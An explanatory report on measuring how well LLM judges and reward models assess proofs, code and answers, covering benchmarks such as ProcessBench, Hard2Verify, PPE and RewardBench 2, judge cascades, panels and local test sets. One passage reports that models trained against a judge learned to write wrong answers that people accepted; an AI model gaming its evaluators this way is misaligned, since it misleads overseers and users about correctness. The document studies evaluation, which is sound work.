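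That is far below GPT-6 Astra's 93% on JudgeBench, but the tasks differ. The reviewer sees one implementation instead of two, within a much larger body of code. Hidden tests decide whether the implementation is correct, and a model wrote the specifications from those tests. Cuadron and Gupta had three families of models check each specification against its tests, but a reviewer may still miss a requirement that the specification conveys poorly. The result shows that a high score on contest pairs doesn't carry over to reviewing a project.

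A model that reviews one program at a time can also be too strict or too lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently reject correct code as not meeting its requirements, while the models in the study of program properties more often accepted faulty code. Testing with pairs hides both problems, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient with both programs can still rank them correctly.

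The BOBA projects could supply harder pairs. On average, a model completed 51% of the 20-request sequences on a single attempt, but 71% on at least one of eight attempts, so a model often succeeds and fails at the same sequence. Testers would need to pair implementations of the same request that were built on identical code, because otherwise a judge might reject a program for an error inherited from an earlier request.

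### Long proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference answer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) notes that human labels are hard to avoid for proofs in ordinary language. Some researchers translate the proof into a formal language that a program can check, but someone still has to confirm that the translation means the same as the original.

Proofs are also difficult for judges, because each line after a false claim can still follow from the one before. A judge that checks only for this will accept all the later lines. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that such an error can be invisible on the surface.

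*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) shows how high accuracy can mislead in judging proofs. The best models scored above 90% on ProofBench, a set of graded proofs. The researchers then had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all with critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, an accuracy of 85%, but the seven it accepted were all wrong. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments solved the problem.

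*LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from recent research papers. Human experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs that an LLM judge had accepted. The judge also rejected some proofs for imprecisions that mathematicians would ignore. Smaller models may be worse judges. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the smaller models it tried were either too inaccurate or biased towards proofs by particular models.

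In these benchmarks, judges mostly assess one proof at a time. Once experts have graded a model's proofs, testers can pair a correct one with a flawed one. The experts also need to mark where the flawed proof goes wrong, because choosing the better proof doesn't show that the judge found the error.

### Naming the first wrong step

A judge that picks at random gets half of all pairs right. A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. In the mathematics illustration, a judge that wrongly objected to "x + 4/x is at least 4" would still choose answer A. Requiring it to name the first wrong step in answer B would reveal the mistake. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* average about nine steps, so a judge that guessed the first wrong step would rarely be right.

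*ProcessBench* (2024) made finding the first error in a solution a standard test. The model reads a solution divided into steps and gives the number of the earliest wrong one, or −1 if they are all correct. It only has to find the earliest error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid for the wrong value. PRMBench, another early test, is larger, with 83,456 step labels according to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), but an LLM inserted its errors into correct solutions.

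Hard2Verify uses natural errors and harder problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level questions, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. A specialized model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker models failed mainly because they marked almost every step as correct.

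GPT-5's results show how much stricter this test is. When it labelled every step, its balanced accuracy was 89.7% at deciding whether a solution contained any error and 76.7% at identifying the first one. If both figures come from the same labels, its accuracy on correct solutions is the same in both tests, so the 13-point difference comes from the flawed ones. Since flawed solutions count for half of balanced accuracy, GPT-5 would then have rejected about 26% of them while placing the first error at the wrong step.

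GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell to 70.6% when it was asked directly for the first wrong step instead of a label for every step, probably because labelling forces a model to examine each one. Longer thinking also helped, with the open model gpt-oss-120B rising from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort on the step labels, on a scale that penalizes a model for accepting or rejecting nearly everything. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss model gave no meaningful gain.

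The errors that judges miss are often gaps in an argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, although human annotators had marked them wrong.

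## Using the scores to choose and deploy a judge

Suppose a model answers one question 20 times and gets it right ten times. Reward model X gives its highest score to a wrong answer and ranks the other nine wrong answers below every correct one. Reward model Y ranks nine correct answers above every wrong one but puts the tenth last. The 20 answers form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and both reward models rank 90 of those pairs correctly. But if a developer uses each model to pick the best answer, X picks a wrong one and Y picks a correct one.

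A hard-pair score measures how often a judge is wrong, but the harm also depends on which answers it misjudges. Which errors do the most harm depends on whether the judge is used to pick an answer for a user, train a model or rank several models.

### Picking the best of many answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE, a benchmark designed to predict how useful a reward model will be without the expense of training a model with it. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena. The other tests correctness, as JudgeBench does, but with far more answers per question.

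Four models each answered up to 500 questions from each of five existing benchmarks. They answered each question 32 times, and automatic checkers graded the answers. The researchers generally kept a question only if the model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time, partly to exclude cases where the model had guessed the correct letter. This left 2,555 sets of 32 answers.

They drew five pairs from each set, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Both judges and reward models can compare these pairs. They also had the reward models choose the best of K answers, for every K from 1 to 32, and recorded how often the chosen answer was correct. A good reward model should do better as K grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a correct answer. But it is also more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

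When reward model X chooses among K answers drawn at random from its 20, it returns a correct one 50% of the time at K = 1 and 78% at K = 3. The rate falls back to 50% at K = 10, because half of the samples then contain the overrated answer, and to 0% at K = 20, when all of them do. Frick and colleagues found a similar decline in practice on the coding questions, where many reward models chose worse answers as K increased beyond some point. A developer who plans to choose among 32 answers should therefore test the judge on sets of 32, not only on pairs.

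Claude 3.5 averaged 68% on the pairs with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own solution first, and 59% with a different prompt. The gap was 23 points in mathematics but only two in code, which supports the earlier suggestion that writing a solution helps mainly when the judge can match final answers. Using different prompts for two models could easily reverse their ranking.

The other warning is that length was still a clue in the coding pairs, even though both answers in each pair came from the same model. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer answer, was right on only 31% of these pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would then have scored about 69%, more than all but one of the judges and reward models in the comparison.

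### Training a model

Frick and colleagues trained copies of the same base model, each with a different reward model, and put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that voters liked less. This is evidence against choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score. It doesn't show that the score is a bad measure of correctness, because voters often miss factual errors.

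Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to predict results better. About 70% of its 1,865 questions are previously unreleased requests from real users. Most earlier benchmarks reused questions from the tests that developers run on finished models, so a correlation between scores on the two could partly come from the shared questions.

For most questions, the judge has to find one good answer among four. Guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, which leaves a wider range of scores between a useless judge and a strong one. The task is also closer to best-of-N selection, since the judge fails if it rates even one wrong answer above the good one.

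| Domain | Questions | How the researchers separated good answers from bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLMs judged each answer separately and had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | They took a majority vote over sampled answers, then checked every item by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, then people checked every item |
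| Focus | 495 | The bad answers respond to a slightly altered request |
| Ties | 102 | They wrote the questions with help from AI models and checked them by hand |

The "ties" questions have several correct answers. If the question asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score red and green about equally and brown well below both. A model that gives red 5.0, green 4.0 and brown 3.5 ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is twice the gap between green and brown. Training on those scores would push a model harder towards saying "red" than away from saying "brown". The scoring for this domain therefore accounts for the size of the gaps, which ordinary pair accuracy ignores.

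Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-N selection. For training, they claim only that the benchmark gives a helpful signal. In their experiments, a reward model could do much worse in training if it was built on a different line of models from the model being trained, so the highest-scoring reward model may be the wrong choice for a particular developer. Liu and colleagues' evidence for RM-Bench was similarly inconclusive and came from only four reward models.

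The overall score can also mislead developers who care mainly about correctness. It weights the six domains equally, so mathematics counts for only one-sixth. Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average in the original results, 84.1% against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, however, Gemini led by 89.8% to 77.6%. Both models now have successors, but any average over unlike tasks has the same problem.

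In general, a score predicts best-of-N results better than training results, probably because best-of-N only requires the judge to choose well among answers the model already gives. During training, the answers shift toward whatever the judge rewards. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, learned to write wrong answers that people accepted. Before a full training run, a developer should do a short one and check the resulting answers with something other than the judge used in training.

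### Ranking models: the case against close pairs

Hard pairs may be a poor test for a judge whose job is to rank models. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the usual tests of judges give too much weight to pairs close in quality, where mistakes do little harm to a ranking.

Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each item i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

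P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Suppose three chatbots have strengths 3.0, 2.9 and 0. The strongest should beat the second 52.5% of the time and the weakest 95.3% of the time. If a judge prefers the weakest to the strongest, that is strong evidence of a mistake, because the opposite verdict was 20 times as likely. Preferring the second to the strongest is unremarkable, since the opposite verdict was only 1.1 times as likely. In general, the natural logarithm of this ratio equals the gap in strength.

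This shows how surprising an error is, but not how it affects the ranking. Any reversed verdict takes one win from one chatbot and gives it to another, however far apart they are in the true ranking. The distance between them matters when errors accumulate. Suppose a judge compares each pair of seven chatbots once and gets six of the 21 verdicts wrong. The table shows each chatbot's wins if the errors fall on the six pairs of neighbors in the true ranking, or on the six pairs at least four places apart.

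| True rank | No errors | Wrong on neighbors | Wrong on distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Both judges are 71% accurate, but their errors affect the ranking differently. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the number of wins. Errors on neighbors mostly cancel, because a chatbot in the middle wrongly beats the one above it and wrongly loses to the one below. The ranking stays correct except for ties at the top and bottom. Errors on distant pairs always take wins from strong chatbots and give them to weak ones, and here they leave no ranking at all.

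Brocai and Becker found a less extreme version of the same pattern in a simulation. All their simulated judges agreed with the simulated human choices 60% of the time, but the ranking got worse as the disagreements moved to distant pairs.

The researchers then tested six small models on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of reading, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and they measured how often it preferred the same text both times. Over the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. On the closest quarter the correlation was only 0.25, indistinguishable from zero with so few points. Gemma-3-4B preferred the same text in both orders on just 22% of the reading pairs, but its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano,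 which was consistent on 78%.

This is good evidence against rejecting a judge for inconsistency alone when it will rank items of widely varying quality. It is weaker evidence about hard pairs, because the experiment measured consistency rather than whether the judge picked a correct answer, and the 12 points come from only six judges. More importantly, the argument applies to items that are close in quality, and the answers in a hard pair only look close. It hardly matters which of two essays with nearly the same grade a judge prefers, because they are nearly equally good. A correct proof and a subtly wrong one may look equally good, but choosing the wrong one is as bad as choosing obvious nonsense.

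Brocai and Becker concede that their concern has less practical importance for tasks such as mathematics and code, where an objective answer exists and the candidates differ clearly in skill. However, the leading models often don't differ clearly in skill, and Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when a leaderboard has to separate models of similar ability.

The objection is weak for best-of-N selection. The candidates all come from one model, so they tend to be similar, and no later comparison corrects a bad choice. Test pairs from a single model closely reproduce the decision the judge has to make.

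For rankings, a moderate hard-pair score may be good enough. Suppose chatbot A gives the correct answer in 70% of the pairs where only one of two chatbots is right. A judge that errs on 20% of pairs, whichever chatbot is right, would give A 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the wins. A still ranks higher, though the developer needs about three times as many questions to show it with the same confidence. If the judge errs much more often when A is right than when B is right, more questions won't help. Testers can check for this bias by calculating the judge's accuracy separately for the pairs A should win and the pairs B should win.

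### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can use different judges for different pairs. Li and colleagues tested a two-stage arrangement in which JEV decides the pairs where its confidence is high and GPT-6 Astra decides the rest.

JEV is a hosted service from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities without written reasoning. TypeSafe AI charges only for input. In one test, JEV took a median of 0.15 seconds per judgment and cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments. GPT-6 Astra took 1.89 seconds and cost $12.18, about 277 times as much.

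The arrangement works as follows:

1. JEV judges a pair in both orders.
2. A program averages the two probabilities for each answer.
3. If the higher average reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, JEV's choice stands.
4. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its choice is final.

If JEV gives answer A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first and 0.75 when A comes second, the average is 0.86. This is below a threshold of 0.9, so the pair would go to GPT-6 Astra.

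Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 on 96 pairs and fixed it before scoring 1,610 others. JEV passed 31% of these on to GPT-6 Astra. The two judges together were right on 93.4% of the 1,610 pairs, against 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, a gain of 0.9 points (interval 0.2 to 1.7), and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone. Two judges can beat the stronger one because they make different mistakes.

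Most of the 1,610 pairs were the easier ones from RewardBench, so the separate results are more useful than the combined ones. The table also includes a later live test on new pairs, which used a threshold for each set chosen on 100 pairs from that set.

| Pairs tested | Threshold | Passed on | Two stages | GPT-6 Astra alone | Share of its fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 | 0.90 | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
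| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers, 270 | 0.90 | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE correctness, 400 | 0.95 | 68% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers, 170 | 0.99 | 89% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

On hard pairs, the arrangement keeps the stronger judge's accuracy mainly by relying on that judge. The 9% saving in the last row is hardly worth the trouble of running two systems. The arrangement makes more sense for mixed work in which many comparisons are easy.

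Comparing costs with GPT-6 Astra also makes the savings look larger. Over all the public material in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra at about half the fee, so a developer could save a good deal just by switching judges. Adding JEV in front of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the cost further, to 17% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, with accuracy of 91.2% against 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. However, Li and colleagues calculated the figures for this combination after seeing the results.

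The method needs a first-stage judge that is unsure when it is wrong, so not every cheap judge can replace JEV. With Gemini 3 Flash as the first stage, accuracy on JudgeBench was 4.4 points below GPT-6 Astra's. With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy was less than a point lower, but the model was confident enough on only 8% of the JudgeBench pairs, so the fee was still 98% of GPT-6 Astra's. JEV also has weaknesses, notably confident errors when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

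Choosing the threshold also needs care. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, a threshold of 0.7 looked safe on the 96 pairs used to choose it but lost 4.8 points on the JudgeBench pairs. Only 32 of the 96 pairs had come from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the loss. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a threshold separately for each kind of work, using about 100 labeled pairs and a pessimistic estimate of the loss.

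The developer scores each labeled pair −1 if only the stronger judge alone is right, +1 if only the two-stage arrangement is right, and 0 otherwise. If n pairs have an average score d and a standard deviation s, the pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy is d − 1.645s/√n. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which this estimate is no worse than −2 percentage points. On 100 PPE pairs, for example, a threshold of 0.9 lost two points, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3, so the developer raised the threshold to 0.95.

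In repeated draws from the benchmark pairs, choosing by the average alone led to a loss of more than two points 40% to 50% of the time. Choosing by the pessimistic estimate cut this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. But if all 100 records are 0, the formula for that estimate gives a loss of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even though a true loss rate of nearly 3% would produce no losses in 100 pairs about 5% of the time. The chosen threshold should therefore be tested on fresh pairs before deployment.

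The researchers' connections matter because the results favor a commercial product. All four work at Carnegie Mellon University. Their acknowledgments list the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a university measurement center and free API credits from OpenAI, whose models were among JEV's competitors, but no support from TypeSafe AI. A bigger concern is that TypeSafe AI hasn't published JEV's training data, so Li and colleagues can't rule out that JEV had seen some of the public benchmark pairs. The local test described below would avoid that problem.

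### Panels of judges

Another way to combine judges is to have several vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the developer pays for three judges and gets the accuracy of one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real panels come to independence. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this average, φ, into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

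effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

If new judges were as correlated as these, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Using judges from different developers helped little, since their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of judges from the same developer. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

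The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, a task much closer to judging hard pairs, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 92.7% compared with 95.5%. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened 319 times on the sentence questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of this correlation may come from the labels, because when a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. The sentence questions were also often ambiguous, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. But even on questions where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

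Panels can do badly on hard pairs too. In a separate study of how to combine judges, Li found that the majority vote of 38 judges was right on 70.4% of JudgeBench pairs. Weighting all 38 by their accuracy on labeled pairs raised this to 73.9%, but using only the best three gave 80.3%. Weak judges may still help estimate how likely a verdict is to be right, if the developer has labeled pairs for learning how informative each judge's vote is.

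Before paying for a second judge, a developer should count the errors the two share. If each judge is wrong on 20 of 200 pairs and their errors are independent, they would share about two. If they share 12, the second judge can correct at most eight of the first judge's mistakes. The same limit applies to the two-stage arrangement. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra also misjudged 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong, so no threshold could have corrected those 15.

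### Building a small local test set

Public scores can help a developer shortlist three or four judges. To choose among them, the developer needs pairs that resemble the answers the judge will see. A few hundred questions are enough to catch serious problems.

1. **Collect the questions.** Take about 300 recent questions from the intended use, in their usual proportions, and keep only those with an answer that a program or an expert can check. Don't use questions that have already served to develop the prompt.
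2. **Sample the answers.** Have the model whose work the judge will assess answer each question at least eight times, at its normal settings. Keep the questions with mixed results, as in JudgeBench. If fewer than 200 remain, add harder questions.
3. **Make one pair per question.** Choose answers of similar length. Usami and colleagues allowed a difference of at most 20 words and 25%. Then read at least 50 pairs, including the reasoning in the answers marked correct, and fix or drop any with a doubtful label.
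4. **Add two small checks.** Use 30 questions for style-crossed pairs and another 30 for pairs of identical answers.
5. **Fix the whole setup.** Do this before looking at any results. Run every candidate judge on the same pairs in both orders, and record its cost as well as its verdicts and failed outputs.
6. **Look at each subject separately.** One judge tested by Usami and colleagues passed their overall test on 485 questions but chose the right answer on only 58 of 154 about precise instructions. An average had hidden a failure on almost a third of the material.
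7. **Rehearse the real task.** For best-of-N selection, let the judge choose among all the sampled answers, including those to questions the model always gets right or wrong. Suppose a random answer is correct 60% of the time and at least one of eight is correct for 85% of questions. A judge whose choices are correct 75% of the time has gained 15 of the 25 available points. For a ranking, check whether the errors favor one of the models.
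8. **Keep some pairs back.** If the plan includes a confidence threshold, set it on half of the pairs and test it on the other half.

With 200 pairs, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so a developer can use this test to rule out a judge that scores 75% but not to separate two that score 90% and 92%. It is better to choose between those two on price, speed and the share of failed outputs. If the difference in score matters, the developer should label more pairs, concentrating on those where the two judges disagree.

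A judge with a new version or prompt needs to be tested again on the same pairs. When the model being judged changes, the pairs also need to be replaced, because the new model will make different mistakes.
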